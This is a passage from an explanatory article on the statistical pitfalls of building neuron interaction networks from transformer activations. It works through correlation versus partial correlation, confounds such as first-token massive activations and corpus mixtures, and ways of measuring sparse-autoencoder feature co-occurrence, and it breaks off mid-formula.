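# Statistical pitfalls in estimating neuron interaction networks from activations

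## What is a neuron interaction network, and what can an edge in it mean?

A neuron interaction network is a graph built from the recorded activity of an artificial neural network. Its nodes are parts of the model, such as single neurons, and an edge joins two nodes whose activity is statistically related over a body of text. Researchers use these graphs in interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their outputs, and most recent examples come from language models. Two neurons' activity can be statistically related without either neuron acting on the other, so the meaning of an edge depends on the method and text used to draw it.

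### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the model from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds a result back.

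Attention layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's. Between them sit multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons in the strict sense of the word. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on one token. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define the activations of a whole MLP layer in essentially this form:

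a = σ(W γ(h) + b)

Here h is the residual stream as it reaches the layer, γ normalises it, W and b are learned weights and biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that pushes negative inputs towards zero. Each row of W is the direction in the residual stream that one neuron responds to. Another weight matrix sets the direction each neuron writes in.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes this to superposition, in which a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to undo this spreading. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE that takes a residual-stream vector x, computes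 f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and rebuilds x as W_dec f + b_dec. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and f has many more entries than x. Training either penalises non-zero entries or keeps only the K largest, so that few entries are active on any one token. Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction.

Not all papers use "neuron" in the strict sense. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the coordinates of the model's hidden states, of which the small model Pythia-160M has 768 per layer. If these coordinates are axes of the residual stream, a graph of their correlations depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour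 unchanged. The rotation would, however, change the correlations between coordinates. The axes are less arbitrary for MLP neurons, because σ acts on each neuron separately. "Unit" is a neutral word for whatever serves as a node.

### From activations to correlations

Researchers run the model over n tokens and record p units, which gives a p × n matrix of activations. An attention head outputs a vector, so they first have to reduce it to one number. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Its matrix for GPT-2 Small covers 144 heads and about 100,000 tokens. Zheng and colleagues instead build a separate graph for each stretch of 256 to 1,024 tokens. With 768 units, each graph has 294,528 possible edges.

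The covariance of two units A and B is the average product of their deviations from their own means: cov(A, B) = E[(A − E[A])(B − E[B])]. It is positive when the two tend to be high on the same tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so most studies divide by that scale and use the Pearson correlation,

ρ = cov(A, B) / √(var(A) var(B)),

which lies between −1 and 1.

The average E is over all the text the researcher has in mind, but a study runs the model on only a sample of n tokens. The value of ρ over all that text is the estimand, the quantity the study sets out to measure, and the correlation in the sample is an estimate of it. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a correlation network as the graph with an edge wherever ρ differs from zero. Sample correlations are almost never exactly zero, so a study needs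 a rule for choosing edges, such as keeping the largest correlations or testing each pair. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the relation of interest is absent, which here means ρ = 0. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that ρ is not zero, but it doesn't explain why the two neurons are correlated.

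### Four meanings of an edge

In the weakest sense, an edge between neurons A and B means that the two tend to be active together, without controlling for the activity of other neurons. This is a co-activation edge, and a plain correlation is enough to draw it.

Under a stricter rule, A and B share an edge only if they remain dependent once the activations of all the other units are known. The result is called a conditional-independence graph because two units without an edge are independent given the rest. The usual linear measure of this dependence is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing the linear effect of the other units.

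Weight edges can be computed without activations. Elhage and colleagues show that, because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights" that link the two directly. For MLP neurons A and B, the virtual weight is the inner product of A's output weight vector and B's input weight vector. For attention heads, Li and colleagues multiply A's output matrix by each of B's input matrices and take the overall size of each product. Unlike correlations, weight edges have a direction, from earlier layers to later ones.

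Finally, an edge can mean that changing A changes B. Researchers establish such a causal edge by intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they overwrite A's activation and check whether B changes.

A small example shows how far these can come apart. Let an early unit C have activation 1 on French tokens and 0 on all others, and let French make up a fifth of the text. Two later units in the same layer both read C:

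A = C + e_A and B = C + e_B.

The terms e_A and e_B represent whatever else each unit responds to. They are independent of C and of each other, with variance 0.04. The variance of C is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the correlation of A and B is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. Almost any correlation-based study would draw an edge between A and B. But they are correlated only because both depend on C, so they are independent once C is known. A and B are in the same layer, so no weights connect them, and overwriting A does not change B.

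If B is instead in a later layer and receives input from C with weight 1.25 and from A with weight −1, then B = 1.25C − A + e_B. The covariance of A and B is 1.25 × 0.16 − 0.20 = 0. The correlation graph therefore has no edge between A and B, although raising A by one lowers B by one.

| What the edge between A and B means | A and B in one layer, both driven by C | B in a later layer, reading C and A |
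|---|---|---|
| Active together | yes (ρ = 0.8) | no (ρ = 0) |
| Still dependent once C is known | no | yes |
| Linked by weights | no | yes |
| Changing A changes B | no | yes |

A weight edge can also exist without a causal edge. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads manage memory by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote, which frees space in the residual stream. If such a unit erases A's contribution before it reaches B's layer, the virtual weight from A to B remains, but ablating A does not change B.

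The correlation of 0.8 also depends on the mixture of text. If French made up 1% of the tokens, the same two units would have a correlation of about 0.2. On purely French text, C never varies and the correlation is zero. The model's weights are identical in all three cases, so a study that reports a correlation without describing its corpus has not fully specified its estimand.

The set-up is artificial, but real models contain neurons like these. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one neuron in layer 26 that responds to French connectors or conjunctions, and another in layer 23 whose description concerns French tokens indicating possession. C has a German counterpart in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), which describes neurons that respond to German text in general. The paper fixed those neurons at their average activation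 on English text, measured how much worse the model predicted German, and separated the direct effect on the output from the indirect effect. For some three-token sequences, the indirect effect was larger.

Deng and colleagues describe an interaction between French features that fits none of the four meanings. They ablated the two SAE features most specific to French, first separately and then together. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating both harmed the model's predictions of French by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The features therefore interact in the sense that their effect on the output is non-additive. But both are computed from the same residual-stream vector, and neither takes the other as input. The result shows how the pair affects later computation, and on its own it does not justify an edge from one feature to the other.

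Among these studies, the only direct comparison in whole models is between weights and correlations. Li and colleagues tested how well the weight measure predicts the correlation of activity across pairs of attention heads. The coefficient was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. Within thirds of the network it was sometimes higher, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small and 0.40 in the earliest layers of Pythia-160M. These relationships are too weak to infer one graph from the other, though some of the weakness may come from the measures themselves. The weight measure is the size of a matrix, which has no sign, while a correlation can be positive or negative, so strong pathways with opposite effects would cancel in the comparison.

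### Origins in neuroscience and genetics

Interpretability researchers took the practice from fields that had little else to work with. In brain imaging, scanners record a blood-oxygen signal from many regions over time, and neuroscientists correlate the signals between regions. They call the result functional connectivity. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Introduction to correlation networks* that "functional" here effectively means correlational, and they warn that a functional edge does not imply an anatomical one. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) distinguish functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence, from effective connectivity, which is the influence one neural system exerts over another. Functional connectivity corresponds fairly closely to co-activation edges, effective connectivity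 to causal edges, and structural connectivity, the anatomical wiring, to weight edges.

Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both adopted the correlation matrix from this literature. Li and colleagues treat attention heads as brain regions and a varied text corpus as the equivalent of a scan of a resting subject, but they insist that the analogy applies only to method. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks for groups of neurons that resemble the brain's functional networks.

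Geneticists build their own version of these networks from microarrays, which measure how strongly thousands of genes are expressed in each tissue sample. They join genes whose expression rises and falls together. *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008) presents a software package that finds modules of highly correlated genes and the hub genes inside them. Such work relies on "guilt by association", the reasoning that a gene of unknown function probably shares the function of the genes it is co-expressed with.

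Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005), in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, tested the heuristic on 8,341 microarrays and about 900 functional categories. They scored how well co-expression with a category's genes identified its members, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores centred near 0.7, compared with 0.5 when they shuffled the categories. Co-expression therefore carries some information about shared function, though they expected false positives to limit its practical use for many categories. They did not test whether one gene regulates another. Mateos and colleagues point out that two genes can be correlated because a third regulates both, as in the French example. Masuda and colleagues add that differences in temperature, subjects' age and laboratory procedure can also produce correlations.

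### Why interpretability researchers want such graphs

One use of co-activation edges is to group the features of an SAE, which otherwise form a very long, unordered list. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) counts how often features occur together, adjusts for how common each one is, drops the weak links and arranges the rest into "feature families" that run from general concepts to specific ones. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), the chapters of a biology textbook occupy distinct regions of a co-occurrence graph, even though the graph was not trained on chapter labels. Co-activation is enough for this purpose because features that appear on the same passages belong together in a catalogue, whatever mechanism links them.

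A correlation graph can also be useful for prediction even if none of its edges represents one neuron's influence on another. Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the correlation graph of a text, how well the language model predicts that text. For GPT-2, the network accounted for 91% of the variance, compared with 39% for a similar network that used activations directly.

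The more ambitious use is to search for circuits, small sets of units that jointly carry out a task. Li and colleagues observe that existing methods start from a chosen behaviour and look for the units responsible, so they cannot describe the population of heads before someone has chosen a behaviour. They propose using the graph to describe that population and to find candidate circuits for causal tests. The meaning of an edge matters a good deal for this use. In the one-layer French example, a researcher who follows the edge between A and B will test a link that does not exist, although the search may still be worthwhile if it leads back to C. Li and colleagues write that their correlations cannot distinguish direct interactions from shared upstream influences.

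Neuroscientists often settle for correlations because they cannot observe the wiring directly. According to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, until recently the only adult organism with a completely known wiring diagram was the nematode *C. elegans*. In an artificial network, by contrast, anyone with access to the model can record every activation, repeat the run on the same text, and read every weight. Correlations are still attractive because they are computed from activations, which show what happens on real text, whereas weights show only what one unit could contribute to another.

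Even clean recordings do not settle what an edge means. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied the most favourable case for neuroscience, unlimited data from every cell in a circuit. Whenever a method's statistical model did not match the circuit's true dynamics, even sophisticated methods were biased towards inferring connections between highly correlated neurons that were not connected. Measurement noise did not cause this bias, so removing noise would not remove it. Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable in any real-world model. Their networks were recurrent, with signals running in loops, whereas a transformer passes each token's signal forward through its layers, so the size of the bias may differ in transformers.

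## What does a co-activation edge show, and what can produce one without any interaction?

A co-activation edge shows that two units' activations rise and fall together over the sampled text, or that one rises as the other falls. Such edges can carry a lot of information about a model even if most of them join units that do not act on each other. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng et al.) is a useful test case because it uses the edges both to predict a model's performance and to choose which neurons to disable.

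### Predicting performance from correlations

Zheng and colleagues studied models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they took about 10,000 stretches of web text and built a separate graph of a layer's correlations for each text. No text was longer than 1,024 tokens, so each correlation has some sampling error. They then trained probes, small models that predict something from a network's internal state, on 80% of the graphs and tested them on the rest. The main target was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (the exponential of the average negative log-probability it gave each token).

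On GPT-2, the small neural network reached an R² of 0.91, only slightly better than a linear probe, which reached 0.85. With activations as input, both probes reached about 0.40. Results for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B were similar. Most of the information was in the strongest correlations. Removing 90% of the edges made little difference, and R² was still above 0.6 with only 1% of them left.

The comparison with activations is uneven. In the experiments on predicting the dates of artworks and the locations of places, the activation baseline was each neuron's average activation. If the perplexity baseline was the same, the activation probe for GPT-2 received 768 numbers, while the graph has 294,528 distinct correlations. Averaging also discards all variation within the text. The graph is computed from the full record of activations, so it cannot contain information that the record lacks.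 But the result does show that correlations preserve information about performance that the activation baseline loses.

A probe could also succeed by picking up simple properties of the text, such as its length or subject. A follow-up, *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), included controls for this in an experiment on detecting hallucinated answers from three models that take both images and text. Probes on the graphs were right 79% to 91% of the time, compared with 65% to 66% for a probe on average word vectors and 50% to 64% for one on text length. At least for that task, the correlations contain information beyond the text's length and subject.

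### Hub neurons and what ablating them tests

Zheng and colleagues next looked for hubs, the neurons with the highest degree (the most or strongest edges). For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they averaged each model's graphs over the whole dataset and took the top 50 neurons. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every text. They called this stable core a default network, after a similar idea in neuroscience.

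They then set 1% of the neurons in the middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the top hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 69.8% in the largest (14 billion). These appear to be percentages of each model's original score, since a drop of 69.8 percentage points would take any model that started below 94% under the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activation also did serious damage, but at every model size it did less than zeroing the hubs.

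These experiments are good evidence that hub neurons matter to the model, but they do not establish Zheng and colleagues' further conclusion that models use their topological structure for computation. Zeroing a neuron removes its contribution to everything downstream, regardless of how it correlates with its neighbours, so a node can be important even if every edge attached to it is false. In the French example, removing unit C, which detects French, would harm the model, but that would not show whether A and B interact. The edges in these graphs also cannot be direct interactions, because the nodes are coordinates of one hidden state, and no coordinate of a hidden state takes another coordinate of the same state as input.

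He et al. tried to test an edge more directly. They took the most strongly connected pair of neurons in the graph and replaced one neuron's activations with its partner's, with the negative of its partner's, or with random values. Copying the partner did little harm, random values did moderate harm, and the negated copy did the most. They concluded that the graph is informative about relations between neurons as well as about single neurons.

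The size of each change would produce the same ordering without any relation between the neurons. Suppose both activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average squared change to the overwritten neuron is then

- 2(1 − ρ) for a copy of the partner,
- 2 for independent random values,
- 2(1 + ρ) for the negated copy.

With ρ = 0.9 these are 0.2, 2 and 3.8. If a later layer read only the overwritten neuron, the copy would disturb it least and the negated copy most. Overwriting one neuron still tests a node. He and colleagues describe their graph as a view of correlations within a layer "rather than a literal wiring diagram".

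### Shared input from the residual stream

If the edges are not interactions, something else has to produce them, and the architecture of a transformer is one obvious source. All the MLP neurons in a layer read the same residual-stream vector. Leaving aside the nonlinear function σ, the covariance of two neurons in one layer is

cov(A, B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B,

where w_A and w_B are their input weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normalised stream. Two neurons with perpendicular input weights can still have a large covariance if the stream varies along a direction that both of them partly read.

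Hidden-state coordinates are even more prone to this. When an earlier neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream and so changes many coordinates. In GPT-2, a neuron whose output vector has no zero entries contributes to the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Holding that neuron fixed would remove its contribution.

Shared input also explains why neurons with similar roles form clusters. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small transformers and picked out neurons that respond selectively to one semantic role, such as the agent (who did something) or the time. Neurons selected for the same role correlated more with each other than with neurons selected for other roles. We would expect this of neurons chosen because they respond to the same words, whether or not they interact. The correlations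 are also weak evidence of what the neurons do for the model. Ablation showed that agent-selective neurons were important to the task in the small models but interfered with it in the larger ones.

The shared input can be word frequency rather than a concept that a reader would recognise. Any two units that respond to word frequency will be correlated in almost any text, since almost all texts mix common and rare words. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links unusually large hidden-state dimensions in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to how often each token occurred in the training data.

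### Mixtures of topics and languages

A corpus that mixes different kinds of text can create an edge, and can even give it the wrong sign. Suppose half the tokens are computer code and half are ordinary prose. Within each half, A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so each tends to be low where the other is high. Both also average 2 units higher on code than on prose. The difference between the halves adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1 to the covariance and 1 to each variance. Over the whole corpus the correlation is therefore

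(−0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.25.

The graph shows a positive edge between two units that are negatively related in both code and prose.

Real models show different co-activation patterns on different text. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* used independent component analysis, which splits recordings into groups of units that are active together. The paper extracted ten template groups per model and counted how often similar groups appeared in new samples of news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template had 64 matches in code and none in the other three. Another had 50 in news, 10 in encyclopaedia articles and none in mathematics or code. A third had at least 55 in each of the four kinds of text.

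Zheng and colleagues compute a separate graph for each text, so differences between texts can't create edges within any one graph. The graphs still depend on subject matter. When they averaged the graphs for each of ten exam subjects, every pair of averages had a correlation above 0.9, but mathematics, physics and engineering correlated more strongly with each other (above 0.98) than with law (below 0.95). A single text can also be a mixture if it moves between subjects, or between prose and quoted code.

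The image-and-text models are a clearer case because every input mixes two kinds of token. He and colleagues found that hubs were more stable across inputs in graphs computed from all tokens than in graphs computed from only image or only text tokens. They take this as a sign that the full graph captures more persistent centrality. But mixing the tokens could produce the same pattern. If some neurons have very different average activations on image and text tokens, they will be strongly correlated in every pooled graph, and those correlations will weaken when the two kinds of token are separated.

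### Token position and the first token

Position in the text is another shared influence. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied "rogue" dimensions, which have unusually high variance and averages far from zero, in GPT-2 and three other models. These dimensions were strongly related to a token's absolute position and to punctuation. If two units follow the same trend with position, that trend accounts for half of each unit's variance, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is 0.5. This edge would appear whatever the text was about, because every text has early and late tokens.

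The first token causes a more severe problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of hidden-state values are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. These massive activations occur in the same few dimensions for every input, and on very few tokens. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token, but in some other models they also occur on full stops, line breaks or words such as "and".

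The first token develops massive activations almost regardless of its content. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The first token still developed massive activations, even when it was a Czech word. They traced the effect to one channel in the input to an early MLP layer. When that channel's value is large enough, the layer's output spikes in a fixed set of dimensions. They found such a channel in all six models they examined.

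Pearson correlation is very sensitive to a token like this. Take a text of n = 512 tokens and two units A and B that are independent on 511 of them, with mean 0 and variance 1. On the first token, both have the value z. Ignoring sampling error, their correlation over the whole text is

ρ = z² / (z² + n).

With z = 100, the correlation is 10,000 / 10,512 = 0.95, produced by a single token in two unrelated units. If one unit spikes upwards and the other downwards, the correlation is −0.95. Dropping the first token brings the correlation back to about zero.

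The two spikes can differ in size and still produce a correlation. If A's spike is enormous and B's value on the first token is z standard deviations from its usual level, the correlation is about z / √(z² + n). For z = 10 and n = 512, that is 0.40. A unit with a massive activation would therefore correlate substantially with every unit that is moderately unusual on the first token, and would look like a hub.

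Timkey and van Schijndel documented a similar problem with the roles of tokens and dimensions swapped. They compared tokens with each other across dimensions and found that one to five dimensions dominated the result. In one layer of the model XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. A neuron graph compares units across tokens, so a few tokens can dominate. To correct the problem, they standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. That does not help here, because Pearson correlation already standardises each unit and the outlying token remains. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value by its place in the order, is much more robust. In the example with z = 100, it would be about 0.006.

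### Could the first token explain the stable hubs?

The correlation formula that Zheng and colleagues give includes the first token of each text, so massive activations might explain why the same hubs appear in every text. Neither their paper nor the studies of massive activations tested this hypothesis, but several findings fit it.

Both phenomena involve a set of dimensions that does not depend on the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that the affected dimensions spike together in almost fixed ratios, which would create strong correlations between them. They also found that the spikes in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B appear in early layers and last until near the final layer, so they are present in the middle layers where Zheng and colleagues zeroed their hubs. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once the spike has formed,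 the first token's whole hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

The damage from ablation is also consistent with this explanation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37% and perplexity became infinite. When they set the same activations to their average values instead, performance did not change. The model depends on these values, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text. If the hubs are the same dimensions, the damage from zeroing them would not be evidence of interactions.

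Other findings count against the hypothesis, at least in its simplest form. If hubs were just the dimensions with the largest activations, zeroing the highest-activation neurons should have done about as much damage as zeroing hubs, but it did less. That argument would be weaker if the ranking used signed values, because it would have missed dimensions with large negative spikes, such as one in LLaMA2-7B that averages about −1,500 on the affected token. There are also far more stable hubs than massive dimensions, about 40 compared with two in each of the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues describe in detail. For the hypothesis to hold, the extra hubs would have to be dimensions that are moderately unusual on the first token. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and colleagues found that ablating hubs did the most harm at layer 0, whereas massive activations usually form a few layers later.

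A researcher could test this by recomputing the graphs without the first token or punctuation and checking whether the same neurons are still hubs. Repeating the ablation with each hub fixed at its average value would show whether the model depends on how the hub varies or only on its usual level.

### Co-occurrence of sparse features

Each SAE feature is zero on most tokens. Researchers usually record only whether a feature is active on each token, then count how often two features are active together. This raw count depends heavily on how often each feature fires. If features a and b are independent and fire on shares P(a) and P(b) of N tokens, they will be active together on about N × P(a) × P(b) tokens, so two common features will have a high count even if they are unrelated.

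Researchers have several ways to adjust for this:

- The conditional share is the joint count divided by the number of times a fires. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses this measure on features of scientific abstracts and keeps pairs above 0.1.
- The Jaccard index is the joint count divided by the number of times at least one of the two fires. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses it on sentences, paragraphs and chapters of a biology textbook.
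- Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ of P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)). It is zero when the features are independent.

The following invented pairs, in a sample of one million tokens, show how differently these measures behave.

| Pair | a fires | b fires | Both fire | Conditional share | Jaccard | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common, independent features | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
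| A rare feature that fires only with a common one | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| Two rare features that often coincide | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.0 |
| Two very rare features that coincide once | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 17.9 |

A cut-off of 0.1 on the conditional share would accept the independent pair in the top row. A feature that fires on more than a tenth of the data passes that cut-off with every feature that is independent of it. The Jaccard index is low for the second pair, even though one feature never fires without the other, because the index can't exceed the lower firing rate divided by the higher one. PMI is highest for the last pair, whose features fire together on only one token. A minimum joint count would remove such pairs, but it would also remove some real relations between rare features.

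Firing rates can also create an apparent hierarchy. In the feature families of *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, edges run from a frequently active "parent" to less active "children". For astrophysics abstracts, the typical parent occurred with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children occurred with each other. But if the features were independent, a parent that fired ten times as often as each child would give a ratio of ten. To show a real hierarchy, the ratio has to exceed what the firing rates alone would produce.

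Co-activation edges also depend on which features are included and how long each unit of text is. Two features that never share a sentence can still share a chapter, so the same data yield denser graphs when the units are longer. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* removes features for punctuation, formatting and general discourse before drawing edges, partly by comparing the biology book with textbooks on history and geology. Without this filter, the graph would mostly reflect how the model handles any text. The filter also favours features concentrated in particular chapters, which makes it less surprising that the finished graph recovers the chapters. For links between layers, the paper builds a separate graph from a transcoder, a sparse network that maps one layer's residual stream to the next. It does not treat co-occurrence as evidence of mechanism.

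### Thresholds

Whatever the measure, most studies keep only the strongest pairs. Masuda and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to set the threshold, although results often depend on it. A fixed cut-off, such as ρ > 0.5, gives some texts many more edges than others. Because many network statistics depend on the number of edges, two groups of texts could appear to differ in structure when they differ only in average correlation. Keeping a fixed share of pairs, such as the top 1%, gives every text the same number of edges, but more of the edges are then likely to be noise in texts with weak correlations than in texts with strong ones.

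No single correlation threshold reliably separates direct from indirect relations. Masuda and colleagues give an example in which units i and j each interact with k but not with each other. The correlations with k are 0.7 and 0.6, and the indirect correlation between i and j is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the direct edges. In another part of the same network, the direct correlations might be 0.3 and 0.4 and the indirect one 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 removes all of these, and a threshold low enough to keep both direct edges would also keep the false edge between i and j.

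Correlations also tend to form triangles, in which three units are all connected to one another. If A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with C, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Clusters of mutually connected units are therefore weak evidence of modules in the model. Masuda and colleagues note that thresholded graphs have many triangles even when the data are independent random numbers.

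Some methods avoid relying on a single cut-off. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* follows its threshold with a maximum spanning tree, which joins units through the strongest available links without forming a loop. A tree is easy to read, but because the method rules out loops, it would have no triangles even if the features interacted in threes. Keeping every correlation as a weight avoids discarding information, but it also keeps the correlations produced by indirect relations.

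### The case for marginal graphs

Despite these problems, graphs of plain correlations have the advantage of needing less computation than more elaborate ones. A layer of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 coordinates and about 13 million pairs, but a single pass over the data is enough to compute every correlation, without fitting a model or inverting a matrix.

Pairwise correlations are also well defined. The correlation of A and B depends only on those two units and the corpus, so recording a third unit does not change it. It is defined whenever both units vary and their variances are finite. Two groups that record different sets of units from the same model and text should get the same value for any pair they share, apart from sampling error.

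The graphs are also fairly stable. Zheng and colleagues trained a pair of probes to recognise when two graphs came from the same text run through different versions of a model. They compared one version of Pythia-160M with versions trained for up to 16,000 more steps. The matching score stayed above 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A graph that changed with every small update would be of little use, but stability is not evidence that the edges are interactions, since an artefact of the first token would be stable too.

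Masuda and colleagues describe correlations as a relatively inexpensive substitute for data on direct connections. They can help researchers choose what to study first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zheng and colleagues disabled the lowest-degree quarter of neurons in a middle layer, and the model still scored over 51% on MMLU. With WANDA, an established pruning method, it scored 30%. Edges can be useful for this purpose without being interactions, as long as neurons with many strong correlations tend to matter more than neurons with few. Both the pruning and the hub ablations support that.

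## What changes when the other neurons are held fixed?

If two neurons are correlated only because they share an input, they should be unrelated on tokens where that input has the same value. Conditioning on the other neurons is a way to check this. The calculation uses recorded activations and leaves the model unchanged, so "holding a neuron fixed" here does not mean ablating it.

### Conditional independence and partial correlation

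Let R be all the units in the graph other than A and B. A and B are conditionally independent given R if, for every value r of those units,

p(a, b | r) = p(a | r) p(b | r).

Someone who already knew R on a token would learn nothing more about B by seeing A.

With hundreds of units, no two tokens are likely to have the same r, so researchers can't apply this definition directly. They usually use the partial correlation instead. *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits* (Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the correlation between the errors from two regressions, one predicting A from R and the other predicting B from R.

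One matrix gives the partial correlations of all pairs at once. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the p units and has an inverse, then Θ = Σ⁻¹ is the precision matrix, and the partial correlation of units i and j is

−Θ_ij / √(Θ_ii Θ_jj).

For Gaussian data, Θ_ij = 0 means that x_i and x_j are independent given all the other units, so the network has no edge between them. This follows from the density, which is proportional to exp(−½ xᵀΘx) when all means are zero. The only term in xᵀΘx that contains both x_i and x_j is 2Θ_ij x_i x_j, which vanishes when Θ_ij = 0. With the other units fixed, the density then splits into one factor that depends on x_i and another that depends on x_j, so the two are independent. For non-Gaussian data, a zero guarantees only that no linear relation remains between them.

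When a researcher regresses unit i on all the others, the coefficient of unit j is −Θ_ij / Θ_ii, so a missing edge means a zero coefficient. Sparse estimators such as the graphical lasso set many off-diagonal entries of Θ to exactly zero.

### Chains, common drivers and common effects

Three small examples show what conditioning removes and what it adds. In a chain, A feeds B and B feeds C. Suppose neighbouring units have a correlation of 0.6. A and C are related only through B, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With three units, the partial correlation of A and C given B is

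(ρ_AC − ρ_AB ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²)).

The numerator is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, so the edge between A and C disappears. The edges A–B and B–C remain, each with a partial correlation of 0.51. A correlation graph with a threshold of 0.3 would include all three edges.

Suppose a common driver D feeds both A and B, so that A = D + e_A and B = D + e_B, where D and the two noise terms are independent and each have variance 1. A and B each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If D is in the graph, the partial correlation between A and B holds D fixed. Only the independent noise terms remain, so the partial correlation is zero. The French example has the same structure with different numbers.

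Conditioning on a common effect does the opposite and makes independent units correlated. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let a third unit be E = A + B + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. On tokens where E equals 2, B is probably low when A is high, because their sum must be roughly the same on all of these tokens. E has variance 3 and a covariance of 1 with both A and B. Fixing E therefore subtracts 1/3 from the variances of A and B and from their covariance, which leaves variances of 2/3, a covariance of −1/3, and a partial correlation of −0.5.

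| Structure | Correlation of the pair | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain A → B → C (pair A, C) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Common driver A ← D → B (pair A, B) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Common effect A → E ← B (pair A, B) | 0 | −0.5 |

Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, give a formula that covers all three cases. Number the units in the order in which the system computes them. Let W_jk be the weight with which unit j feeds unit k, and let σ_k² be the variance of unit k's own noise. For j before k,

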